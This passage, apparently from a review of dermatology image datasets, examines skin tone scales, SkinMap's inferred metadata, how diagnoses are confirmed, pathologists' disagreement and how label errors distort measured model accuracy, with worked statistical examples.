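Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, designed a scale based only on colour, which Google published in 2022. Raters compare the skin in an image with ten swatches, from very light to very dark, and choose the closest. They don't have to infer from colour how easily the skin burns, as they do with Fitzpatrick's scale. Monk's scale also has more steps for dark skin.

The Monk Skin Tone scale doesn't remove the effects of lighting, camera and screen, and raters still differ. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested the scale with professional photographers and a much larger group of trained crowd workers. Annotators could reliably match an expert's ratings, even in difficult lighting, but those in different parts of the world applied the categories in systematically different ways. The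 researchers recommend using annotators from varied backgrounds and collecting more ratings per image.

SCIN's American and Indian annotators also disagreed. Averaging more ratings from one country would reduce random error but not the difference between countries. If a dataset omits the raters' location, users can't tell how its Monk ratings would compare with ratings from elsewhere.

The Monk and Fitzpatrick scales cannot be converted exactly into each other, because people with the same skin colour can react differently to the sun. The best way to compare them is to label the same images with both. DermaCon-IN, a dataset of 5,450 clinical images from India, has expert annotations on both scales.

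### Calculating the individual typology angle

The individual typology angle (ITA) describes skin tone using a formula instead of a rater's judgement. The formula uses two numbers from a standard system for describing colour. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the result to degrees. A higher angle means lighter skin. By the usual cut-offs, skin is very light above 55°, light from 41° to 55°, intermediate from 28° to 41°, tan from 10° to 28°, brown from −30° to 10°, and dark below −30°.

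A patch of skin with L* of 65 and b* of 15 has a fraction of 15/15, or 1, and an angle of 45°, which counts as light. If L* is 60 instead, the fraction is 10/15 and the angle is about 34°, which counts as intermediate.

A small change in lighting can cause this. With the camera's settings fixed, if about 17% less light reaches the sensor, L* falls from 65 to 60 and b* falls slightly, to about 14. The angle is then 35°, still intermediate. If 41% less light reaches the sensor, L* drops to 52, b* to about 12.6 and the angle to 9°, which moves the same person from light to brown. With L* at 65, a yellow cast that raises b* from 15 to 20 also lowers the angle, to 37°.

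Researchers can avoid most of these problems by measuring skin with an instrument that has its own light source. The International Skin Spectra Archive, which an international team including Xiao published in 2025, holds more than 15,000 of these measurements from over 2,000 people. Each one records how much light the skin reflects at different wavelengths, and a shared protocol makes results from different places comparable. According to the University of Leeds, the team is collecting measurements in Tanzania to cover more of the range of dark skin. The archive can show how skin colours vary, but it can't supply the missing tone for an old photograph.

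To calculate ITA from a photograph, software must first find the healthy skin and exclude the lesion, hair and shadows. It then converts the remaining pixels to L* and b*, averages them and applies the cut-offs. Researchers choose how to do each step, and earlier colour corrections, like those made to HAM10000, also affect the result.

Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2020) were among the first to use ITA on dermatology datasets, in *Fairness of Classifiers Across Skin Tones in Dermatology*. They trained a model to separate healthy from diseased skin and calculated ITA for images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and from SD-198, a set of clinical images. Most images in both had angles between 34.5° and 48°, which they associated with lighter skin. This supports the view that dark skin is scarce in these datasets, but it is weaker support for sorting individual images by ITA, because the 41°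 cut-off between light and intermediate skin falls in the middle of that range.

In *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) compared four ITA-based methods on the 2018 ISIC images to check how much researchers' choices matter. They found high disagreement between published studies. Because the images were the same, the patients and the lighting can't explain the differences. Two teams could each test a model on "dark skin" from that dataset but use largely different patients.

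### How SkinMap fills in missing fields

Software can also learn to predict skin type from labelled examples. Gröger and colleagues built the largest system of this kind, SkinMap, for their atlas of 29 datasets. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in December 2026. *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026), a report on the study by the Austrian medical news site Gesund.at, gives the same number of datasets and also describes dark skin and children as rare in them, but gives no percentages. It adds that the University Hospital of Basel is trying out a clinical application. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

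Gröger and colleagues matched the metadata fields across datasets and turned them into short captions, such as "Benign skin lesion on right leg, male, aged 60-69." They then trained eight models to match images with captions and three on images alone. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. The team joined the 11 embeddings for each image and compressed them to 1,024 numbers.

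They then trained a linear probe for each field they wanted to fill in: skin type, age, sex, body region and geographic origin. A linear probe is a very simple model that takes the embedding as its input. For an image with embedding z, it calculates a score for every skin type k:

score for type k = w_k · z + c_k

Here w_k is a list of 1,024 weights, one for each number in the embedding, and c_k is a constant. The probe assigns the type with the highest score. During training, the software uses images with a recorded skin type to adjust the weights until the recorded type tends to score highest. The embedding stays fixed. For age, the team used a similar method that predicts a number instead of a category.

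The skin type probe was trained on at most about 33,000 labelled images and filled in the missing skin type labels for the rest, which accounts for the 97.1-point gain in coverage. Coverage of geographic origin rose by 54.3 points, and the average gain across all fields was 50.7 points.

#### What the completed archive looks like

In the completed archive, skin types II and III make up 78.9% of images and types V and VI make up 5.8%. Children under 18 account for 3.0%, people aged 30 to 49 for 48.4%, and female patients for 43.7%. Most images come from North America, Western Europe and Australia.

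Gröger and colleagues compare these shares with a global baseline in which types V and VI make up 43.8% and children 31.2%. They describe it as a baseline for dermatology visits, but they built it from a study of outpatient visits, a study of skin types in a diverse group, and population figures from the United Nations and the World Health Organization (WHO). The 31.2% matches the share of under-18s in the WHO's standard population, so it appears to describe the general population rather than dermatology patients. An archive dominated by skin cancer would contain few children even if its collectors had sampled their patients perfectly.

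The percentages are also shares of images rather than patients. Total body photography, in which software cuts many small tiles out of pictures of a patient's whole body, supplied 401,059 images, or 35% of the archive. Almost all of these images came from adults with fair skin in Europe and North America. One patient can contribute many tiles, so the share of patients with dark skin could be quite different from 5.8%.

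The preprint also reports that new datasets have kept adding diseases on skin types I and II, though more slowly than before, while the range of diseases shown on types V and VI has stayed close to zero. It describes the category of children with types V and VI as effectively empty.

The claim that the group of children with type V or VI skin is "effectively empty" is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of datasets. The list includes PASSION, which the paper describes as a paediatric dataset from sub-Saharan Africa with 4,145 images of common conditions in pigmented skin. Those images would be only 0.4% of the archive, but about 12% of its images of children. Unless most of these patients have type IV skin or lighter, the group should contain thousands of images. Either "effectively empty" means small compared with the rest of the archive, or some of the labels are wrong.

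Some of SkinMap's findings don't depend on predicted skin types. To measure novelty, the team calculated how far the embeddings of each year's new images were from those of the most similar older images. They divided this by the distance they would get by drawing the same number of images at random from the older ones. A ratio near 1 means the new images add little variety. Despite rapid growth, the ratio has mostly stayed close to 1, apart from a jump in 2024 when the total body images arrived. The embeddings also revealed a gap in the coverage of nail disease. *Auditing a Scientific Field through its Representations* (2025), the project's web page, counts about 7,800 nail images but fewer than 200 for each of several important conditions, including melanoma under the nail.

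### What a classifier's errors do to a small percentage

When a group is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong estimate of its size. In a hypothetical archive of one million images, 2% (20,000) show dark skin. A classifier correctly flags 80% of those, or 16,000, but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980,000, or 29,400. The 45,400 flagged images give an estimate of 4.5%, more than twice the true share, and only 35% of them show dark skin.

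In general, if p is the true share, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the reported share r is:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the true share:

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

The table applies this to SkinMap's 5.8%. The error rates are hypothetical.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | True share if the classifier reports 5.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 1% | 6.1% |
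| 60% | 1% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 1.1% |

The false positive rate matters most because the classifier has many more chances to make that mistake. Raising it from 1% to 5% cuts the share of positive results that are correct from 6.1% to 1.1%, although a classifier with either rate would look accurate in most tests.

None of these values is close to the 43.8% in the baseline. If types V and VI made up 43.8% of the archive, SkinMap would have to miss at least 87% of the images that show them to estimate 5.8%, which is very unlikely. The finding that public datasets contain too little dark skin is therefore much more certain than the 5.8% figure.

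The project page, *Auditing a Scientific Field through its Representations*, gives the share of types V and VI as 11.0%. This differs from the preprint's figure by about 59,000 images, although the page's archive has only two fewer images. The page also gives the share of patients aged 18 or under as 2.3%, while the preprint gives 3.0% for the narrower group under 18. Neither document explains the differences. Because the images barely changed, the most likely cause is a change in the labels, the embedding or the probes.

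A method that predicts age by minimizing squared error also tends to give predictions too close to the average, especially when the images contain little information about age. This would lower the estimated share of children and raise that of the middle age groups. With an R² (the usual measure of fit) of 0.74, a person's predicted age is on average about 74% as far from the mean as their true age. SkinMap scored 0.74 on its internal test and 0.40 on PAD-UFES-20. If the average age in an archive is 50, a ten-year-old would get an average prediction of about 20 in the first case and 34 in the second, and would count as an adult in both. This effect can't fully explain the low figure for children, since they make up only 2.8% of the images with a recorded age.

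### How well the validation answers the objection

Gröger and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that their estimates are good enough. They first measured performance with the macro-F1 score. For each skin type, the F1 score combines the share of its images that the probe identifies correctly with the share of the probe's predictions of that type that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores across all types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

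| Test set | Categories | SkinMap | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test images | Separate skin types | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Internal test images | Grouped skin types | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| DDI | Grouped skin types | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Separate skin types | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The SkinMap embedding was not trained on DDI or PAD-UFES-20, so these datasets are the most informative tests. SkinMap performed about as well on DDI as on familiar sources, which is encouraging. On PAD-UFES-20 it was only slightly better than guessing, although two established dermatology models, MONET and PanDerm, scored 0.16 and 0.15, below the guessing baseline. The scores may be low partly because PAD-UFES-20 has only one type VI image, so one mistake can reduce that category's score to zero.

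The preprint does not make clear whether the team tested the probe that filled in the archive or trained a new probe on each of these datasets. It also reports scores on PAD-UFES-20 for whether a lesion itched, bled or had grown, which are not fields that SkinMap filled in, so those scores probably come from new probes. If the skin type scores do too, they show that the embedding contains information about skin type, but not that the original probe works on photographs from an unfamiliar clinic.

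The original probe may have relied partly on where an image came from. SkinMap identifies an image's geographic origin with a macro-F1 of 0.86 on the internal test, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Datasets differ in cameras, backgrounds and framing, and some contain mostly light or mostly dark skin. A probe could therefore do well on familiar sources by recognizing the source and predicting its usual skin type. The team tried to limit such shortcuts by training some of the models on different mixtures of datasets. Remaining shortcuts could explain the lower score on PAD-UFES-20, but so could the rarity of type VI.

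Both outside test sets also consist of clinical photographs, whereas much of the archive doesn't. Only 33,000 images in the whole archive were labelled with a skin type, so at least 92% of the total body tiles must have had no such label. Good performance on Stanford's clinic photographs is weak evidence of good performance on these tiles, which show a mole and a little surrounding skin. Labelled dermoscopic images exist, including a skin tone set from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Separate scores for each image type would show where the estimates are reliable.

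The paper also reports that most mistakes were between neighbouring types, such as V and VI. The 5.8% combines V and VI, so confusing those two doesn't change it, but confusing IV with V does. Macro-F1 doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, so the most useful number for checking the 5.8% would be the share of type I to IV images that the probe classifies as V or VI.

A second argument is that the unlabelled images are no more diverse than the labelled ones, because the completed archive has a similar distribution of skin type and age to the images that had labels from the start. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labelled images are not a random sample of the archive. They come disproportionately from datasets whose creators cared about skin tone. Fitzpatrick17k has enough labels to account for about half of them, and 13.5% of its labelled images show types V and VI.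 A probe also tends to predict the most common types in its training data when an image contains little information about skin type. Some similarity between the two distributions would therefore appear even if the probe worked badly on unlabelled images.

In the third check, five practising dermatologists assessed 150 cases, and across the metadata fields they agreed with SkinMap more than with one another. This suggests that SkinMap's errors are no worse than the ordinary differences between experts working from photographs. That is a low standard for skin type, though, because experts disagree so much about it.

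A model can agree with dermatologists more often than they agree with each other by giving middling answers. Suppose five dermatologists rate the skin in an image as types II, III, III, III and IV. Only three of the ten possible pairs of dermatologists agree, or 30%. A model that answers III agrees with three of the five dermatologists, or 60%. Matching the typical opinion is useful if that opinion is right. If all five misjudge an image because it is badly lit, a model trained on similar ratings will probably make the same mistake.

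### When an estimate is good enough

Estimated skin tone is good enough for describing an archive if the conclusion would hold at any plausible error rate. The conclusion that types V and VI are scarce in public datasets meets this standard, but a claim that their share rose from 5% to 6% does not, because a small change in the false positive rate could produce the same increase. Comparisons between image types or between years also require the classifier to make errors at similar rates in both groups. SkinMap's finding that disease coverage on dark skin has stayed near zero is therefore less certain than its overall results, because the kinds of images in the archive changed greatly over the period.

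People who need a more precise figure can check a random sample by hand. If raters assessed 2,000 randomly chosen images and found 5.8% with type V or VI skin, the margin of error from sampling would be about one percentage point. The raters would make mistakes too, but the sample would easily be large enough to tell 5.8% from 11.0%. The team could also use it to estimate the sensitivity and false positive rate for the correction formula, especially if they checked extra images from the flagged group.

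Judging how well a diagnostic model works for a group of patients requires much better labels, because labeling errors mix the groups together. In the hypothetical archive with 2% dark skin, suppose a model detects 40% of cancers on dark skin and 70% on other skin, and that cancer is equally common in both. If a tester grouped the images by the classifier's labels, only 35% of those flagged as dark skin would actually show it. The measured detection rate would be about 59% in the flagged group and 70% in the other. The gap of 30 percentage points would appear to be about 10, and in a small test set it might not show up at all.

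Errors in software estimates of skin tone may vary systematically with lighting. Software that relies on pixel colour will tend to mistake dark skin for light in bright photographs and light skin for dark in dim ones. Poor lighting can also make diagnosis harder, so a diagnostic model could appear to perform badly on dark skin when the actual cause is dim photographs.

Classifiers are still useful for finding images that people should look at. In the example, raters who check only the 45,400 flagged images would find 16,000 with dark skin, compared with about 900 expected in a random sample of the same size. They would miss the 4,000 dark-skin images that the classifier did not flag, which may be the palest or most brightly lit. This is an acceptable way to gather cases for testing accuracy by skin tone if the researchers describe the method and several raters confirm each label. Skin type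 recorded in person or colour measured with an instrument would be better, and collectors of new datasets can obtain either while the patient is in the room.

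## How diagnoses are confirmed and how wrong labels distort test results

Testers count a model's answer as correct when it matches the reference label, but these labels vary in quality. One melanoma label may come from a pathologist who examined the tissue, and another from the caption of an old teaching slide. When a label is wrong, testers may mark a correct answer as wrong or a wrong answer as correct.

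### Routes to a reference label

Histopathology is the usual standard for confirming skin cancer. A pathologist examines thin, stained slices of tissue and can see what a photograph can't show, such as whether abnormal cells have grown into the deeper skin. But the diagnosis is still a visual judgement, and it covers only the tissue on the slide. Staff can also match a report to the wrong lesion.

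For moles, doctors can use follow-up instead. They photograph the mole at several visits and treat a lack of change as evidence that it is benign, since melanomas tend to grow. This can't rule out a very slow-growing melanoma, and it doesn't show what kind of benign lesion the patient has.

Confocal microscopy images living skin at nearly single-cell resolution, so a doctor can inspect a lesion without cutting it out. It shows only the upper layers of the skin, and interpreting the images takes training.

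Expert consensus means that several doctors looked at an image and agreed on the diagnosis. Their agreement shows that the lesion looks typical of that diagnosis, but it can't reveal a cancer that looks harmless. The value of a consensus label also depends on who the doctors were, how many saw each image and how they settled disagreements. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024) asks the creators of medical image datasets to report these details.

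Dataset creators can also copy the diagnosis from medical records. The clinician who recorded it examined the patient and may have known the biopsy result or how treatment went, but the diagnosis may also be a first guess that nobody updated. The clinician's training matters too. *Deep learning models across the range of skin disease* (Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues, 2024) discusses a review of 64 models for conditions other than cancer. Some developers used dermatologists' diagnoses as the reference, some used those of primary care doctors, and some mixed the two.

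An atlas caption gives the diagnosis the contributor or editor believed was correct, usually without the reason. Daneshjou and colleagues could not tell whether pathology had confirmed the cancer diagnoses in three atlases that several studies used.

### Why doctors seldom biopsy benign lesions

Doctors biopsy benign lesions mainly when they look suspicious, because a biopsy costs money, leaves a scar and doesn't benefit a patient with an obviously harmless mole. As a result, the benign lesions with the most reliable labels, those confirmed by biopsy, are unusually hard to judge. *An approach to the dermatological classification of histopathological skin images* notes that in one dermoscopic dataset, experts often find images with stricter confirmation harder to judge, especially benign ones.

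A test set that includes only biopsied lesions has better labels, but its benign cases are harder to diagnose than those in a clinic. Adding lesions that nobody biopsied makes the mix more realistic, but some labels will be wrong.

Including only biopsied lesions in a test set can change the results a great deal. Suppose a model correctly classifies 60% of the benign lesions that looked suspicious enough to biopsy and 95% of the other benign lesions. Its specificity is 60% on a test set of only biopsied lesions, but about 80% on a test set where 42% of the benign lesions were biopsied.

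### How often pathology confirms the label

Of the 70 studies that Daneshjou and colleagues reviewed, 56 involved skin cancer. In 36 of those (64.3%), pathology had confirmed every malignant label. The other 20 may vary widely in quality, because they could include studies with only one unconfirmed cancer as well as studies with no confirmed cancers.

Wen and colleagues found a record of histopathology in public datasets for 9,995 of 14,536 images of skin cancer (68.8%) and for 21,857 of all 106,950 images (20.4%). The total includes 20,220 challenge images whose diagnoses the organisers had not published. Excluding these, the share with histopathology is 25.2% overall and about 16% among images that don't show one of the three main skin cancers.

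Sixteen of the 21 datasets included a description of how the diagnoses were obtained. Users of the other five can't tell how the diagnoses were made, and a pathologist may have examined a lesion even if there is no record of it. Where contributors filled in the ISIC archive's optional field for the confirmation method, testers can calculate results separately for lesions with a pathology report.

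### HAM10000 class by class

Tschandl and colleagues used four methods to confirm diagnoses in HAM10000, three of them only for benign lesions. They accepted follow-up only for moles (nevi) in which a dermatologist on the team, with more than 20 years' experience of follow-up, saw no change over three visits or 1.5 years. They used confocal microscopy for some benign keratoses on the face. They accepted consensus for typical benign lesions only when two team members independently gave the same unequivocal diagnosis.

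They didn't publish a count of methods for each class, but their rules imply the following.

| Class | Images | Method of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,113 | Histopathology |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | Histopathology |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | Histopathology |
| Moles | 6,705 | Histopathology, follow-up or consensus |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | Histopathology, consensus or confocal microscopy |
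| Vascular lesions | 142 | Histopathology or consensus |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | Histopathology or consensus |

Overall, 53.3% of the images have pathology results. If these include all 1,954 images in the first three classes, about 42% of the benign images also have pathology results.

The 2021 review by Daneshjou and colleagues contradicts itself on how HAM10000's melanoma labels were confirmed. Its table lists consensus as their source, but also marks the dataset as meeting the standard of pathological confirmation for every cancer. The second entry fits the rules that Tschandl and colleagues describe. Two other reviews, *Skin Cancer Detection* and *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, contain a more serious error. Both swap the counts for moles and melanomas, which would make melanoma 67% of the dataset instead of 11%.

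The confirmation method is also closely linked to the camera. One Vienna imaging system, MoleMax, supplied 3,954 of HAM10000's images. Of these, 3,720 show moles and 24 show melanomas, and only 1.2% have pathology results. At least 55% of the dataset's moles therefore have no pathology result and come from a system that supplied almost none of the dataset's melanomas. A model could score well partly by recognizing MoleMax images and calling them benign.

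The team also excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, such as a probable mole that could still be an early melanoma. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes some of the cases doctors find hardest, so a model may do worse in a clinic than on these images.

### How often pathologists disagree

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) tested how reliable pathology is for melanocytic lesions, which are growths of pigment cells such as moles and melanomas. In the study, 187 pathologists in ten US states each diagnosed 48 of 240 biopsy slides. Their diagnoses were grouped into five classes by risk, and a panel of three experienced dermatopathologists set the reference diagnoses. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists examined the same slides again without being told they had seen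 them before.

| Class | Example | Agreed with the panel | Same class on second look | Panel would confirm in ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common mole | 92% | 77% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% | 26% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 51% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 78% |

The researchers had chosen many difficult cases, so to estimate the error rate in ordinary practice, they reweighted the results to match the mix of diagnoses in a large health plan, where 83% of biopsies were class I. With that mix, the panel would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses. That figure mostly reflects ordinary moles and is a poor guide to the accuracy of melanoma labels. The panel would move 16% of the lesions diagnosed as invasive melanoma (classes IV and V) down to class I or II.

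These pathologists saw a single slide and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague, as they might at work, so their everyday diagnoses are probably somewhat better. The panel's diagnosis is also an opinion, since no biological test can confirm it.

#### A panel of eight in Germany

The more recent *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems among specialists. Eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 lesions that doctors at eight German university hospitals had removed because they might be melanoma. The pathologists classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (still confined to the top layer of skin), mole or other.

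All eight pathologists agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). The most experienced pathologist decided the remaining 72. Agreement was worst for early disease. All eight agreed on only ten of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, and they reached no majority on 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas up to one millimetre thick.

The panel also disagreed with the hospital's own pathologist on 118 lesions (14.9%), but about half of these disagreements would not affect a test that asks whether a lesion is melanoma. Of those, 33 were about whether a melanoma was invasive, and 25 moved a lesion from mole to other. The panel removed the melanoma label from 41 lesions, about 14% of the roughly 300 that the hospitals had labelled melanoma, and added it to at least 15 that the hospitals had called moles.

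Even if the panel was always right, a model that matched it on every lesion would score a sensitivity of only about 86% against the hospitals' labels. In some cases the hospital may have been right, since the panel had no extra stains, confocal findings or clinical photographs. At one hospital, where two people must check every melanoma diagnosis and staff routinely use special stains, the panel disagreed with only 5.7% of diagnoses. At the other hospitals with enough cases to compare, it disagreed with 17.5% to 19.3%. Double-checking probably helped, but the hospital's patients may also have had lesions that were easier to diagnose.

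Disagreement can be even higher in referred cases. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, specialists at a regional referral centre for melanoma re-examined 121 melanocytic lesions and reached a different diagnosis for 68 (56%). Five of the diagnoses changed from benign mole to melanoma. Pathologists also disagree about lesions that do not come from pigment cells. In *Variability in the Histopathological Diagnosis of Non-Melanocytic Lesions Excised to Exclude Melanoma*, five pathologists examined 44 such lesions and split between benign and malignant on some of them, though not on the seven that were basal cell carcinomas, cysts, a dermatofibroma or an angioma.

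In *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology*, Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues (2021) recommend histopathology as the standard for confirming skin cancer, although they warn that its labels can be noisy. They ask researchers who confirm cancers by another method to discuss how many errors to expect.

### Labels for rashes and other conditions

Most images of rashes have no pathology result, so checking their labels usually means reviewing the photograph again. Groh and colleagues had dermatologists examine a random sample of 504 images from Fitzpatrick17k. The dermatologists judged 69.0% to be diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% to be mislabelled. Most of the others were consistent with the label but did not confirm the diagnosis.

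Allowing only for sampling error, about 2% to 5% of the dataset's 16,577 images are mislabelled, or roughly 300 to 830. The true number of wrong diagnoses could be higher, because this check finds only labels that look wrong. It would miss a harmless lesion mislabelled as melanoma if the lesion looked exactly like one.

The SCIN dataset instead keeps the uncertainty in its labels. Up to three dermatologists reviewed each contribution, and each could name several possible conditions and rate their confidence in them. The dataset combines their answers into a list of conditions with weights that add up to 1.

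Suppose a rash has weights of 0.5 for eczema, 0.3 for contact dermatitis and 0.2 for ringworm. If a tester keeps only the top diagnosis, a model that answers contact dermatitis scores zero. With the full list, the tester can give that answer a score of 0.3, or limit the test to cases where one diagnosis clearly leads. But the weights describe the dermatologists' opinions, so a weight of 0.5 for eczema doesn't mean that half of such patients have it.

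### What independent errors do to a test result

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 lesions, of which 200 are cancers. The reference labels have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model has a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels.

| | Labelled cancer | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cancers | 180 | 20 |
| Actually benign | 80 | 720 |
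| Total | 260 | 740 |

The model flags 171 (95%) of the 180 correctly labelled cancers and eight (10%) of the 80 benign lesions mislabelled as cancer. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 179 of 260, or 68.8%.

Of the 740 lesions labelled benign, 720 are benign and 20 are cancers. The model classifies 648 of the benign lesions and one of the cancers as benign. The tester counts all 649 as correct because they match the labels, so the measured specificity is 87.7% (649/740).

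The general formula for measured sensitivity is:

measured sensitivity = (p × Sr × Sm + (1 − p) × (1 − Cr) × (1 − Cm)) / (p × Sr + (1 − p) × (1 − Cr))

Here p is the share of lesions that are cancer, Sr and Cr are the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and Sm and Cm are those of the model. The numerator is the share of lesions that both the reference and the model label as cancer, and the denominator is the share that the reference labels as cancer.

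A perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of only 69.2% on this test, because 80 of the 260 cancer labels are wrong. That is almost the same as the score of the model with a true sensitivity of 95%. Measured sensitivity also depends heavily on how common cancer is. With the same model and equally accurate labels, it is 86.5% if half the lesions are cancers and 37.3% if only 5% are. Two teams could therefore report very different sensitivities for the same model even if their labels were equally accurate.

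### When the model and the labels share mistakes

Doctors' labelling errors and a model's errors are often related, because the lesions that mislead doctors can also mislead a model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) notes that label errors in cancer datasets are more common for some diagnoses than others. The link is stronger if the model learned from labels by the same kind of doctors who labelled the test set.

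The next table keeps the model's true sensitivity at 95% and its true specificity at 90%, and changes only which lesions it gets wrong. Half of its mistakes in the second row, and all of them in the third, are on lesions whose reference label is also wrong.

| Model's mistakes | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the reference's mistakes | 68.8% | 87.7% |
| Half shared with the reference | 82.7% | 92.6% |
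| All shared with the reference | 100% | 98.6% |

In the third row, the model flags all 80 benign lesions wrongly labelled as cancer in the reference, and each counts as a success. The ten cancers it misses are all labelled benign, so they count as successes too. From the test results alone, the model would seem nearly perfect.

Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) showed this with real labels in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*. They used 804 dermoscopic images with biopsy results, half of melanomas and half of moles. An average of 21 dermatologists, many of them junior, had judged each image. They trained one model on the dermatologists' majority vote and another on the biopsy results, then tested both models on 384 of the images against each set of labels.

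| Training labels | Accuracy against majority vote | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The first model ranked higher against the dermatologists' labels but was about ten percentage points worse against biopsy, so someone who had only the dermatologists' labels would have chosen it.

The published error rates also show that the first model tended to make mistakes on the same images as the dermatologists. It agreed with their majority vote on 75% of the test images, compared with about 55% if its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs.

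The images were few and difficult, and the researchers tried only one type of network, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Regardless of those details, a model that learns to imitate doctors will do well when the test treats the same doctors' opinions as correct.

Random errors in training labels can be less harmful, because a model may still learn the overall pattern. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* (2025), researchers added wrong labels to the training data for models that classify microscope slides. The models tolerated up to 10% wrong labels in a task with two categories and up to 20% in tasks with more. Errors in test labels are still a problem, because a model can't average them out, and the results offer little reassurance about systematic errors like those in the dermatologists' majority vote.

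### What the number needed to biopsy shows

Daneshjou and colleagues also question consensus labels, citing evidence that dermatologists perform 7.5 biopsies for each melanoma they find. They conclude that many images a panel labelled melanoma without pathology may not show melanoma.

The number needed to biopsy is the inverse of the share of biopsied lesions that are melanoma (Marchetti, Yu and colleagues, 2020, *Number needed to biopsy ratio and diagnostic accuracy for melanoma detection*). A value of 7.5 means that 13.3% of the biopsied lesions were melanomas.

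A doctor who sees a one in ten chance of melanoma may well remove the lesion, because missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a mole. Asked for the most likely diagnosis, the same doctor would say it was a mole. A decision to biopsy therefore isn't a diagnosis of melanoma, and the 86.7% figure doesn't mean that 86.7% of melanoma labels are wrong.

Suppose doctors biopsy 75 lesions and find ten melanomas, so the number needed to biopsy is 7.5. One panel looks at photographs of the lesions and labels ten as melanoma, eight of them correctly, so 20% of its melanoma labels are wrong. A less careful panel labels 20 as melanoma and is also right about eight, so 60% of its melanoma labels are wrong. The number needed to biopsy is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the panels' labels.

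The number of biopsies per melanoma also varies with the setting. Petty, Ackerson and colleagues (2020) combined 29 articles covering 398,549 biopsies and excisions, and found 22.62 per melanoma in primary care, 9.60 in dermatology and 5.85 among pigmented lesion specialists. These numbers don't measure labelling errors. If they did, even the specialists would be wrong about 83% of the lesions they called melanoma. The number of biopsies per cancer also varies with the disease. MDedge's *Study evaluates number of needed to refer, biopsy for diagnosing a melanoma* describes 707 patients at one US centre, where doctors performed 7.5 biopsies per melanoma but only 1.5 per case of other skin cancer.

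Studies that recorded doctors' diagnoses and then compared them with pathology provide better evidence. In the German study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the diagnoses came from individual dermatologists who had seen the patient, not from panels judging photographs. The published counts imply that the dermatologists gave melanoma as their main diagnosis for roughly 400 lesions. The expert panel rejected about 40% of those diagnoses.

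In the study by Hekler and colleagues, the dermatologists' majority vote labelled 397 images melanoma, but biopsy showed that 136 of them (34%) were moles. This more direct evidence makes it plausible that many unconfirmed melanoma labels are wrong, even though the 7.5 figure doesn't support that conclusion.

The 34% can't simply be applied to other datasets either, because half of those images showed melanoma. If only 20% had, and the dermatologists had made errors at the same rates, 68% of their melanoma labels would have been wrong. But all the moles in the study had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and dermatologists would mistake fewer ordinary moles for melanoma. To find a dataset's error rate, its creators would need pathology results for a representative sample of the lesions their panel labelled.

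## How disease names and categories differ between datasets

Two datasets can label the same disease differently even when all their diagnoses are correct, because their creators divided skin disease into different categories. Bowen's disease, an early skin cancer, shares a category with a precancer in one popular dataset and with invasive cancer in another. A model trained on the first set of categories will get images of Bowen's disease wrong when tested on the second, even if it recognizes the disease well.

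Wen and colleagues found between two and 260 lesion categories per dataset, with a median of seven. Even the ISIC challenges changed their categories from year to year, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable. In 2017, ISIC asked teams to tell apart melanomas, moles and seborrhoeic keratoses. The 2018 challenge had seven categories, and the 2019 challenge had eight plus "none of the others".

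### Five diseases in four datasets

Actinic keratoses are scaly patches on sun-damaged skin that can develop into cancer. In Bowen's disease, also called squamous cell carcinoma in situ, the cancerous cells are only in the top layer of the skin. In invasive squamous cell carcinoma (SCC), they have grown deeper. Seborrhoeic keratoses are harmless wart-like growths, and solar lentigines are flat brown sun spots.

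The table shows the category that each disease falls into.

| Disease | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
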